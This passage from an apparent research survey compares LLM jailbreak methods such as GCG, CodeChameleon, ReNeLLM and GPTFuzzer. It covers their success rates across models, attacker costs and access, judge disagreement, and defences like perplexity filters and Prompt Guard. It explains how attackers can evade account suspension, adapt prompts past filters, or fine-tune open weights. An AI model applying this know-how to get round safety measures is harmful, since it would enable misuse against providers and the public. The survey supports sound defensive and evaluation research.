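But the request in this experiment was in plain words, so nothing bypassed recognition. The researchers only removed the model's chance to open with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers the simpler explanation that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reaches the same view from a similar test. This could also explain CodeChameleon's success without assuming a separate recognition stage. The reply begins as a programming exercise, so by the time the model states the decoded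 request, the reply has passed the point where refusals usually occur.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. In the three open chat models it examined, the internal representations at the last token of the user's request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template grouped by whether the model would refuse.

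The researchers computed a direction for each distinction by subtracting one group's average representation from the other's. They then asked the models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. When they shifted the representations in the harmfulness direction, the models began to answer that the requests could cause harm. When they shifted them in the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".

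Zhao and colleagues also applied these measures to successful jailbreaks. GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless. So a model can have something like the two stages that Lv and colleagues propose, and a jailbreak can still succeed after the first stage has worked correctly. The study didn't test ciphers or code.

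*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to CodeChameleon. CodeAttack succeeded on 61% of 100 requests, averaged across 11 models. When a second copy of each model screened the same prompts for harmful intent, only 2% passed. As with ReNeLLM, the models could detect the problem when asked to look for it. However, Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often the screen would reject harmless requests in the same format, so the strange code, rather than the harmful intent, may have triggered the rejections.

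In the CodeMimicry study, Liang and colleagues compared successful, failed and harmless code prompts on Llama 3 8B. The successful prompts had representations close to those of harmless code and lacked the features associated with refusal. This could mean that the model failed to detect the harm, or only that nothing triggered a refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that code models fine-tuned on harmful data complied with harmful requests even though their representations still clearly indicated harm. Because fine-tuning changes the model rather than disguising the request, the same may not be true of code prompts.

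The hypothesis helped in designing an attack, but the experiments in the CodeChameleon paper don't establish it. A more direct test would track the harmfulness signal while a model decodes a rearranged request. If the signal rose once the request was readable and the model still answered, the problem would be that the model recognised the harmful intent but failed to refuse.

### Code attacks on newer models

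If safety training now covered requests in code, the published code attacks should have stopped working. For *CodeMimicry*, Liang and colleagues ran three of them on eight newer models, apparently with 50 AdvBench requests each. The ASR in per cent was:

| Target | CodeChameleon | CodeAttack | EquaCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 36 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 34 | 100 |
| GPT-5 chat | 94 | 6 | 84 |
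| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 20 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 4 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 62 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 44 | 88 |

CodeChameleon's fixed prompt still worked on most requests with every model except Llama 3.1 70B. All three attacks did worse on Claude Sonnet 4 than on its predecessor, which suggests that Anthropic had improved its defences. Two of the three did better on the newer Llama model than on the older one. In *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), CodeChameleon was also the strongest of the existing attacks across six models.

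In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested later models with a stricter judge, which counted only replies with the highest harmfulness score as successes. CodeChameleon succeeded on 71% of requests with Gemini 3 Pro, 69% with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Grok 4.1, but only 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its average of 51% was the highest of 14 earlier attacks. CodeAttack's success rates ranged from 1% to 11%.

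CodeAttack's results vary too much between studies to show a trend. Its ASR on GPT-4o was 36% in the table above and 89% in tests by Xu and colleagues. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Xu and colleagues measured 100%, while *BreakFun* (2025) reports 28%, 28% and 68% for CodeAttack's three versions. Xu and colleagues' judge assesses only the reply and counts an attack as successful if the reply contains any information that someone could plausibly misuse, which probably explains some of the difference.

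Models that reason before answering may be more resistant. Xu and colleagues found that CodeAttack succeeded on only 2% of requests to OpenAI's o3 and 3% to o4-mini, and *BreakFun* reports 8% to 9% for gpt-oss-20b. But GPT-5 complied with 51% of requests in the same tests as o3, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the results.

A model may also resist a published prompt without having learned to handle requests written as code in general. CodeMimicry has another model write new code for each request and revise it after a failure. CodeAttack had succeeded on only 4% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4, but CodeMimicry succeeded on 90% within five attempts. Some of that difference comes from the extra attempts, but the result shows that the model was still vulnerable to new code prompts. Safety training for code can also have a different aim. *PurpCode* (2025) describes training a model to reason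 about safety rules when it writes software, for example to avoid insecure functions, which need not teach it to notice a disguised request.

The most recent Claude models look much stronger against static obfuscation, which changes the form of a request without using feedback. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports about 50,000 such attempts on each model, of which 80 (0.17%) succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Fable 5. These percentages are shares of attempts, not of requests, and the study didn't test code tasks separately. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies did better on both models.

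## What each attacker needs

Anyone who can send a message to a chatbot can try CodeChameleon, whereas GCG requires a model's weights and the hardware to run them. A success rate means little to a defender without this information, because most attackers may be unable to carry out an attack that nearly always works. The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box describe only access to the model, so the table also compares queries, computation, other models, human work and reuse. The last row of each column gives the source for its entries.

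| | GCG | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of the target or a surrogate | Replies | Replies | Replies | Replies |
| Queries to the target | 1 to 4 prompts per request, once suffixes exist | Up to 500 for one question, or 50,000 for templates that serve 100 | Up to 20 per request | Up to 150 per request, plus those that build the library | 1 per request |
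| Attacker's own computation | Very large | Small | Small | Large | Almost none |
| Auxiliary models | A surrogate, if the target is closed | ChatGPT to rewrite, RoBERTa to judge | GPT-3.5 to rewrite and judge | Attacker, scorer, summariser and embedding model | None |
| Human-written material | An affirmative opening for each request in the search | 77 templates and labels for 7,700 replies | Rewriting instructions and a task template | Instructions for each role and 50 starting requests | Rearrangement rules, decoding code and a task template |
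| What serves later requests | A universal suffix | Templates | Only the fixed instructions and tasks | The strategy library | Everything except the request |
| Source | Zou and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | *AutoDAN-Turbo* | Lv and colleagues |

### What the attacker can see

The same attack can be white-box for one model and black-box for another. In their comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, Wu and colleagues class GCG as white-box because it uses gradients, but they also list its transferred suffixes among black-box attacks on GPT.

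Using the target model's own gradients often helps. In the HarmBench results that *AutoDAN-Turbo* reproduces, GCG succeeded on 37.5% of requests when it attacked Llama-2-70B directly, while a version designed for transfer succeeded on 22.1%. The transfer version did better on Orca 2 7B (60.1% compared with 46.0%), but that model answered 39.0% of the requests without any attack.

Token probabilities can be enough for a strong attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion put the request and a suffix inside a handwritten template, then improve the suffix by random search, using the probability of a chosen token in the reply as feedback. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) call this attack PRS in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. In their tests on ten open models, it succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG. The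 handwritten template apparently more than made up for the lack of gradients. A provider can block this kind of search by withholding token probabilities, but that wouldn't stop the four methods in the table that use only replies.

An attacker may also not know what instructions the target has received. Companies that build products on a model usually give it a system prompt, which sets its role and manner. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore say that ASR depends on the model, the attack and the state that earlier instructions have put the model in. They computed attack prompts against seven open models in their default state, then tested the same prompts on those models under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as conscientiousness.

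With Llama-2-7B, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 2% of requests in the default state and 58% under the conscientious personality. But with Llama 3.1 8B, one personality reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, from 54% in the default state to 2%. Harmful requests without an attack failed in every state, so the personalities alone did not remove the models' safety training.

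At least one personality raised the ASR in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. This count exaggerates how common the effect is, because the highest of five results will often exceed a single default result by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to 58%. The two studies also report very different results for the same attack. Boreiko and colleagues measured 82% on Llama-2-7B, even with a system prompt that told the model to be safe. They used different requests, a different judge and their own implementation, which could search for up to 100,000 steps.

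### Queries and computation

GCG does its work on the attacker's hardware and GPTFuzzer does much of its work on the target, so neither queries nor processor time alone gives a fair comparison. Boreiko and colleagues use floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. They estimate the cost of running a model as

FLOPs = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

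and count a backward pass, which computes gradients, as twice that. The total includes every model the attack uses.

For a target with 7 billion parameters, one evaluation takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs if the request, suffix and target opening come to 100 tokens, so the 256,000 evaluations in a GCG run take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If GPTFuzzer's prompts and replies together average 1,000 tokens, its 50,000 queries take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on the target, plus the computation ChatGPT uses to rewrite the templates. The token counts are assumptions, but they suggest the two searches use similar amounts of computation. GPTFuzzer's search produces templates for 100 questions, while this GCG run produces a suffix for one request. A universal GCG suffix optimised on 25 requests could take up to 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

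Such a suffix takes at most as much computation to produce as 25 individual ones, so it saves computation if the attacker uses it on more than 25 requests. It also needs few queries to the target. Zou and colleagues tried an ensemble of four suffixes on 388 requests, which took at most 1,552 prompts per commercial model, not counting the repeated replies they checked for PaLM 2.

AutoDAN-Turbo's library takes longer to save as many queries as it took to build. Its successful attacks took 6.7 queries on average, about 46 fewer than PAIR's. If building the library takes 50,000 queries, the attacker saves that many after about 1,100 successes. The settings in *AutoDAN-Turbo* allow far more, with up to 7,500 attempts in the warm-up and 300,000 in the five rounds of lifelong learning. Each attempt also requires the attacker and scorer models. The researchers acknowledge that loading several language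 models takes a lot of computing power and suggest starting from an existing library.

Researchers who publish an attack often do work that attackers would otherwise have to do themselves. Yu and colleagues used over 300 million ChatGPT tokens in their experiments. They released their code and judge, so later users don't have to repeat the hand labelling. CodeChameleon's designers did almost all the work in advance, and each new request needs only a mechanical rearrangement, but the method works only if the target model can follow the decoding rule.

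### A closed service that suspends accounts

Suppose a provider offers a chatbot through user accounts, logs every prompt and reply, and returns no token probabilities. A filter flags half of all attack prompts, and the provider suspends an account after ten flags. An account then lasts about 20 attack prompts on average.

The attacker has access only to replies, so GCG must use a surrogate. The other four methods can run directly on the service, but they use up accounts at very different rates. The query counts below come from other models and only indicate the scale:

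| Attack | Prompts sent | What one account allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, searching on the service | 178 per hard question | About a ninth of one search |
| ReNeLLM | Up to 20 per request | At least one request |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, with a finished library | 6.7 per success | About three successes |
| GCG, with four finished prompts | Up to 4 per request | At least five requests |
| CodeChameleon | 1 per request | About 20 requests |

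GPTFuzzer's search for templates that work on 100 questions would take 50,000 prompts, which would require about 2,500 accounts. The search would also be easy to recognise in the logs because the same questions would appear in plain words hundreds of times inside different stories, often followed by a refusal.

GCG and CodeChameleon send fewer prompts, but those prompts share identical text. A universal GCG suffix adds the same odd string to many unrelated requests, and CodeChameleon puts the same code around every request. Once the provider has identified one case, it can search its logs for the same text. ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo change the wording for each request, so an exact search would miss more of their prompts.

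Mutation attacks need repeated feedback, but the attacker can get it from a stand-in model, where the provider can't observe the attempts. When Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on three other models and kept the best five templates, each new question took at most five prompts on the final target. The provider's logs would then contain only the finished templates. But feedback from a stand-in is less reliable, because a template that works on it may fail on the service. The provider can also update its model or filters, and the attacker would then have to send more prompts to find out what had changed.

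Suspending accounts is therefore most useful against attackers who have to search for a working prompt on the service. It is much less useful against a finished suffix or template, which the provider has to catch with a filter or train the model to refuse.

### A model anyone can download

If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can run the model privately, with access to gradients, token probabilities and as many queries as the hardware can handle. GCG then needs no surrogate model, and GPTFuzzer can search for weeks without risking an account ban. The developer may know who downloaded the model but can't see the prompts or withdraw the copies.

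An attacker in this position may not need a jailbreak prompt at all. They can leave out the system prompt and any separate filters, or write the start of the reply themselves, which was usually enough with the Llama 2 models that Lv and colleagues tested.

The attacker can also fine-tune the model. Wu and colleagues call this the most invasive kind of white-box attack, and cite research in which a small number of harmful examples substantially weakened a model's safety training. The change lasts, so later requests need no suffix or disguise. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and some computing power, but someone able to run GCG on a model already has much of the equipment.

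For a downloaded model, resistance to jailbreak prompts is therefore weak evidence of whether a determined owner can misuse it. Such resistance still matters when a company runs the model as a service. The attacker can then compute a suffix on an identical copy and send the service only the finished prompt. The attacker has the access of the second scenario but leaves only the short logs of the first. The attacker still doesn't know the company's system prompt or filters, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that a different system prompt could make the attack much weaker or much stronger.

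The developer has to do its safety training before release and can't fix the copies people have afterwards. A company running the model can still add filters, keep logs and suspend accounts.

### Comparisons with unequal budgets

Many published comparisons give the attacks different resources, though some appear to treat them equally. Zou and colleagues ran GCG, PEZ and GBDA for 500 steps each, but a GCG step takes more computation. PEZ and GBDA each optimised 16 sequences at once from random starts and kept the best. If each sequence needs one gradient per step, that makes 8,000 gradient computations per method, equivalent to about 24,000 ordinary evaluations. GCG used the equivalent of about 257,500, nearly 11 times as many. PEZ and GBDA did so badly that more steps might not have changed the ranking, but the experiment doesn't test this.

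The main comparison in *AutoDAN-Turbo* includes only black-box attacks, so it uses the transfer version of GCG, which averages 18.6%. This is appropriate for an attacker who sees only the target's replies, but the figure doesn't measure how well GCG works with the target's gradients.

Even the length of the added text can affect a result. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested a new attack on two defences against prompt injection whose designers had allowed attackers 20 tokens. The new attack could add up to 25 tokens before or after the planted instruction, and it succeeded 75% of the time on one defended model and 57% on another. Both the attack and the token limit had changed, so these results don't show the effect of length alone. But when they varied the limit between 20 and 35 tokens, success generally rose with length for both their attack and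 GCG.

Attacks on images have a natural limit, because a large enough change becomes visible. Text has no equivalent limit, and modern models accept very long inputs. Researchers therefore have to choose and justify any limit on a text attack.

### A limit on improbable text

Boreiko and colleagues propose limiting how improbable an attack's text can be and reporting how much computation it takes. They measure improbability with a bigram model, which looks only at pairs of neighbouring tokens. They counted these pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. The probability that token b follows token a is

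P(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times a occurs

They add one to the count for every pair so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of its seven pairs, which is one divided by the geometric mean of their probabilities. It blocks the prompt if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary windows stay below. A prompt can therefore contain a few unusual words, as long as they aren't clustered together. Suppose a common pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a rare pair has one in ten million. A window with five common and two rare pairs has a perplexity of about 13,900 and passes. Replacing a common pair with a third rare one raises the perplexity to about 51,800, and the filter blocks the prompt.

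Unlike the perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tested, this filter doesn't depend on a particular language model. It uses the same limit for every target, and checking a prompt only requires looking up counts in a table.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, with 300 HarmBench requests and the same safety-oriented system prompt throughout. BEAST, the one attack not yet described, uses beam search to extend a suffix one token at a time. They first applied the filter to the original attacks, then adapted each attack to keep only text that passes. The table gives the average ASR in per cent:

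| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The paper gives 9% for the original GCG with the filter, but this is the sum of the ten models' rates, and their mean is about 1%.

The filter stopped nearly all the original GCG and PRS attacks, but the adapted versions recovered most of their success. Jain and colleagues had warned that better methods might do this. Both token-search attacks still did better than PAIR on average, although PAIR writes ordinary prose. GCG's lead over AutoDAN was less consistent, since the adapted AutoDAN did better on four of the ten models.

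A stricter threshold would block more attacks but also more ordinary text. When the threshold let through 95% of ordinary text instead of 99.9%, PRS rarely succeeded on more than a quarter of 50 requests with Llama-2-7B. At the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, but 29% in German translation and 69% in Finnish, so a provider with users in many countries would need different data or thresholds.

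Boreiko and colleagues also compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own perplexity. PRS reached 62% on Llama-2-7B against either filter, but it needed about four and a half times as much computation against the self-perplexity filter. They argue that a test that needs a lot of computation can make a defence look stronger than it is, because researchers run out of computing power before they find attacks that work.

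Their comparison gives every attack the same text limit, requests, system prompt and judge, but the amount of computation differs because each attack follows its own stopping rule. PAIR had 20 parallel conversations of three steps, or at most 60 prompts, while PRS could take 100,000 steps. The paper plots success against FLOPs, which shows how the attacks compare at a given amount of computation, but PAIR's curve ends early, so it doesn't show what PAIR would have achieved with more attempts. The researchers also ran GCG separately for each request, so its results don't include the computation saved by reusing a universal suffix.

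The access that Boreiko and colleagues assume most closely matches that of an attacker who has a copy of an open model that a company runs as a service. They let the attacker use the weights, to find a lower bound on the model's safety, but forbid the attacker to start the model's reply, remove the system prompt or change the chat template. Someone running a private copy could do all three, while someone using a closed service would have no gradients.

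FLOP counts also exclude the work that went into ready-made material. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that copying a jailbreak from a list would count as zero FLOPs, and that the counts for AutoDAN and PRS are too low because both attacks start from prompts or suffixes that someone else prepared. They consider such material less valuable because developers are likely to train new models against it. CodeChameleon, which needs almost no FLOPs to prepare each prompt, is a counterexample because its fixed template still worked on much newer models.

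## Measured success and the effect of defences

### GCG's scores on GPT-4

Published success rates for GCG on GPT-4 range from zero to nearly half. The table gives five of these rates in per cent, with the rate for plain requests where available. The two HarmBench results are those that Goel and colleagues reproduce for comparison with TurboFuzzLLM.

| Test | Model | Request alone | With GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
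| Zou and colleagues, any of four prompts | GPT-4 | 8.0 | 46.9 |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lv and colleagues | GPT-4-1106 | – | 0.0 |
| HarmBench, transferred suffixes | GPT-4-0613 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| HarmBench, transferred suffixes | GPT-4-1106 | 7.0 | 21.0 |

Different versions of GPT-4 can't explain all of this, since the 0.0% and the 21.0% are for the same version. The suffixes probably matter more. The 46.9% is for four prompts with suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, whereas Ding and colleagues' suffixes came from Llama 2 and hardly transferred.

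The requests and judges also differed. HarmBench has its own requests and judges, and only Ding et al. and Lv et al. used GPT-4 as the judge.

GCG also raises the success rate by less than some of these figures suggest. GPT-4-0613 answered 10% of HarmBench's requests with no attack, so the suffixes added only four percentage points, compared with nearly 39 in the original test. For the same reasons, the success rates reported in each method's own paper, 86.6% for CodeChameleon and 46.9% for GCG, don't show that code attacks are stronger than suffixes.

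### Comparisons under common conditions

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench so that researchers could test attacks with the same requests and the same judge. It includes 18 attacks and 33 models, according to *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Of the five methods, only GCG appears in the results that Goel and colleagues reproduce.

Four later studies cover more attacks and defences. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks and eight defences. Chen and colleagues brought together 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences with fixed numbers of queries. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with seven others on seven attacks.

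| Study | GCG | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Open models only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Open models only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Luo and Han | Ready-made suffixes | Yes | Yes | No | No, but CodeAttack |
| Dang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the four includes AutoDAN-Turbo or CodeChameleon. The evidence on those two comes from their own papers and from researchers who used them to test a rival attack or a new defence.

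For JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues wrote or selected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. They attacked nine models one question at a time, allowing up to 50 revisions of each prompt, or 500 steps for GCG. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies. The table gives the ASR in per cent for some of the attacks. DrAttack splits a request into pieces and rewords them, and PRS is the random search from a handwritten template that Boreiko and colleagues also tested.

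| Attack | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 39 | 38 |
| AIM, a handwritten role-play template | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Base64 | 16 | 1 | 49 |
| DrAttack | 63 | 32 | 79 |
| GPTFuzzer | 58 | 25 | 41 |
| PRS | 87 | 55 | 74 |
| PAIR | 64 | 41 | 80 |
| TAP | 65 | 43 | 71 |
| GCG | 57 (five open models) | 48 | – |

Base64 again worked mainly on the more capable models. Handwritten templates worked well on some models and failed completely on Llama 3.1. GPTFuzzer starts from such templates, and its success rate on Llama 3.1 was 14 points lower than that of the plain questions. Chu and colleagues think that strongly trained models recognise both the template and the question. PAIR, TAP and GCG, which revise a prompt according to feedback, were more consistent, with success rates of at least 40% on every model.

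All these averages are hard to interpret because the success rate was already 42% with no attack. Most of those successes came from six categories, including political activities and adult content, which company policies restrict but models often allow. The published category rates for plain questions average about 85% in those six categories and 15% in the other ten. Under attack, the averages were about 66% and 46%. The overall ASR therefore combines two opposite effects: the attacks roughly tripled the success rate on questions that models usually refuse, and lowered it on questions that they usually answer.

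Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem. They took requests from four existing benchmarks and kept those that well-trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused, which left 342 requests in 12 categories.

Luo and Han dealt with it by sending the plain request as many times as each attack was allowed to query the model. They used JailbreakBench's 100 requests and HarmBench's classifier, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

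| Attack | Queries | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 15 | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| None | 36 | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| CodeAttack | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 24 |
| None | 80 | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 |
| GPTFuzzer | 80 | 73 | 39 | 79 | 69 | 34 | 1 |
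| ReNeLLM | 80 | 91 | 81 | 91 | 95 | 87 | 12 |

Sending Vicuna each request 80 times, unmodified, succeeded for 98% of requests, a higher rate than either mutation attack achieved. Vicuna is still a common target in jailbreak research, but a high score on it is weak evidence that an attack works. On Claude Sonnet 4, GCG and GPTFuzzer did worse than repeating the unmodified request, and ReNeLLM did only slightly better.

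CodeAttack beat ReNeLLM on every model while using fewer than half as many queries. This is the best evidence from a common test that a code task can do better than mutation, though CodeAttack is a different attack from CodeChameleon. The comparison is less fair to GCG, which had only 15 queries. Luo and Han used five ready-made suffixes, two of them computed on Llama 2 and at least one on Vicuna, so the Llama 2 and Vicuna columns don't measure transfer alone.

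All four studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it possible to see how far they agree. For Dang and colleagues, who report the share of attacks that fail, the table subtracts that share from 100:

| Study | Request alone | GCG | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 39 | 48 | 25 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| Luo and Han | 22 to 27 | 40 | 79 | 91 |
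| Dang and colleagues | – | 40 | – | 63 |

The studies report very different attack success rates for the same method, from 4% to 48% for GCG and from 18% to 79% for GPTFuzzer. Part of the gap for GCG must come from the choice of questions, because Llama 3.1 answered 39% of those in JailbreakRadar without any jailbreak. The number of attempts probably explains much of the gap for GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM.

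The ranking of the methods is more consistent. ReNeLLM did best of the three in every test on Llama 3.1. It also beat GPTFuzzer on all six models in Luo and Han's tests and on seven of the nine closed models in Chen and colleagues' tests. On Vicuna, however, Chen and colleagues found GPTFuzzer strongest and ReNeLLM weakest. Whether GCG is better than GPTFuzzer depends on the study.

### How judges change the result

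Chen and colleagues also ran 19 judges on the same attacks against Vicuna. The table gives the ASR in per cent according to nine of them. ShieldGemma is Google's equivalent of Llama Guard.

| Judge | GCG | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that matches the reply's opening | 0 | 53 |
| Rule that matches patterns of words | 93 | 32 |
| GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa | 10 | 66 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 88 |
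| GPT-5 | 56 | 87 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 67 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 92 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91 | 82 |
| Mean of all 19 | 58 | 72 |

GCG is almost three times as successful as GPTFuzzer when judged by the pattern rule, but GPTFuzzer is well ahead when judged by GPT-5. The judges' success rates for GPTFuzzer are much closer once the two rules, RoBERTa and ShieldGemma are excluded, but even the large language models' rates for GCG differ by more than 40 points. This may be because suffix attacks produce more replies that begin by agreeing to the request but then fail to fulfil it, which a lenient judge would count as successes.

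The means matter because Chen and colleagues also report them as the ASRs for Vicuna in their main results. A mean that includes 0% from a rule and 2% from a classifier doesn't correspond to any single definition of success.

Chu and colleagues tried to prevent inflated scores by having their judge check that each reply added something beyond restating or translating the question, gave the information the attacker wanted, and contained some of the requested content. In an earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), this judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.84% of 640 replies.

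Luo and Han found lower agreement for HarmBench's classifier, 82% on replies from undefended models and 90% on replies from defended ones, but their samples were harder than usual because they deliberately included experiments with questionable labels. They also tried each plain request 80 times. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of refusals at random, 55% of requests would have at least one apparent success. The observed rate was 9% on both Llama 2 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the classifier seldom mistakes a plain refusal for a jailbreak. Its mistakes probably occur mostly on partial or confused answers, which attacks produce more often.

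### Whether the answers are useful

A reply can satisfy all these judges and still be wrong. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the expertise to assess the quality of the jailbroken answers or compare them with harmful information from other sources. Chen and colleagues define success as a reply that breaks the safety policy and addresses the request, so a reply whose instructions don't work can still count.

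AutoDAN-Turbo's low StrongREJECT scores suggest that many successful attacks produce replies of little use. Even these scores may overstate usefulness, because a model grades the replies without anyone checking the facts. The ASR is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often an attacker gets usable help than to an estimate of it.

### Filtering the input

A prompt filter can look for strange text, known kinds of attack or harmful meaning. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences on their 17 attacks. The table gives the average ASR in per cent for four attacks. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that detects attack prompts, and a self-reminder is an added instruction telling the model to behave responsibly.

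| Defence | GCG | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 64 | 63 |
| Perplexity filter | 9 | 58 | 64 | 63 |
| Prompt Guard | 12 | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 57 | 50 | 63 | 63 |
| Self-reminder | 51 | 50 | 57 | 55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17 | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| All eight together | 2 | 0 | 16 | 36 |

As in earlier tests, the perplexity filter worked against GCG but had no effect on readable prompts. Prompt Guard almost eliminated GPTFuzzer's successes and reduced PRS's success rate from 87% to zero. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the handwritten templates that both attacks start from, which make the resulting prompts look alike. PAIR and DrAttack do not start from a template, and Prompt Guard seldom recognised their prompts.

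Not all mutation attacks have this weakness. In Luo and Han's tests, a newer version of Prompt Guard didn't reduce ReNeLLM's success at all, even though ReNeLLM also has fixed task templates.

Their results also show how each defence affects the model's usefulness. The first two columns of figures give the ASR in per cent on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, respectively, and the last gives the average change in AlpacaEval score on three newer models. DSN is the variant of GCG from *Don't Say No*, and WildGuard is an open classifier that can check prompts or replies.

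| Defence | DSN | ReNeLLM | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93, 94 | 91, 95 | – |
| Perplexity filter on the prompt | 1, 2 | 94, 96 | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 on the prompt | 60, 71 | 94, 96 | −0.8% |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 3, 3 | 60, 72 | −9.6% |
| Self-reminder | 59, 3 | 92, 94 | −6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the conversation | 13, 17 | 39, 41 | −4.1% |
| WildGuard on the conversation | 14, 20 | 38, 35 | −6.8% |
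| Both of these on the conversation | 7, 11 | 11, 9 | −7.4% |

ReNeLLM got past each input filter on at least 60% of requests, because the filter had to miss only one of up to 80 prompts. Against WildGuard, a single run of ReNeLLM succeeded on 25% of requests with Vicuna and repeated runs raised this to 60%, so a filter that looks adequate against one run may do little against repeated attempts.

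None of the four studies tests a defence against a dedicated code attack. Luo and Han dropped CodeAttack before testing defences and kept SequentialBreak, which hides a request within a sequence of other material and had scored higher. A classifier should probably learn to recognise a fixed code wrapper easily, but none of these studies measures this.

### Training the model to refuse

Safety training can add examples of attacks to the cases that a model learns to refuse. It should work best on attacks that resemble the examples. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, and Goel and colleagues reproduce its results alongside those for Zephyr 7B, a model with little safety training. The ASR in per cent was:

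| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 1.0 |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 82.7 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm | 97.5 | 10.5 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The training protected R2D2 against suffixes, and handwritten jailbreaks also stopped working. AutoDAN failed too, which is less surprising because it minimises the same loss as GCG. But attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts based on R2D2's replies still succeeded on most requests. Without any attack, Zephyr answered 83% of the requests, so comparing it with R2D2 can't separate the effect of training against GCG from that of ordinary safety training.

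Ding and colleagues found the same limit when they trained Llama 2 on ReNeLLM's code scenario, as the model remained vulnerable to text continuation. These ASRs don't measure whether a model has also become more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a developer would need to test for that separately after each round of training.

### Changing internal activations

A defence can also act on the model's internal representations while the model generates text. Such a defence should be less sensitive to the form of the attack, because it doesn't have to recognise a suffix, template or code wrapper.

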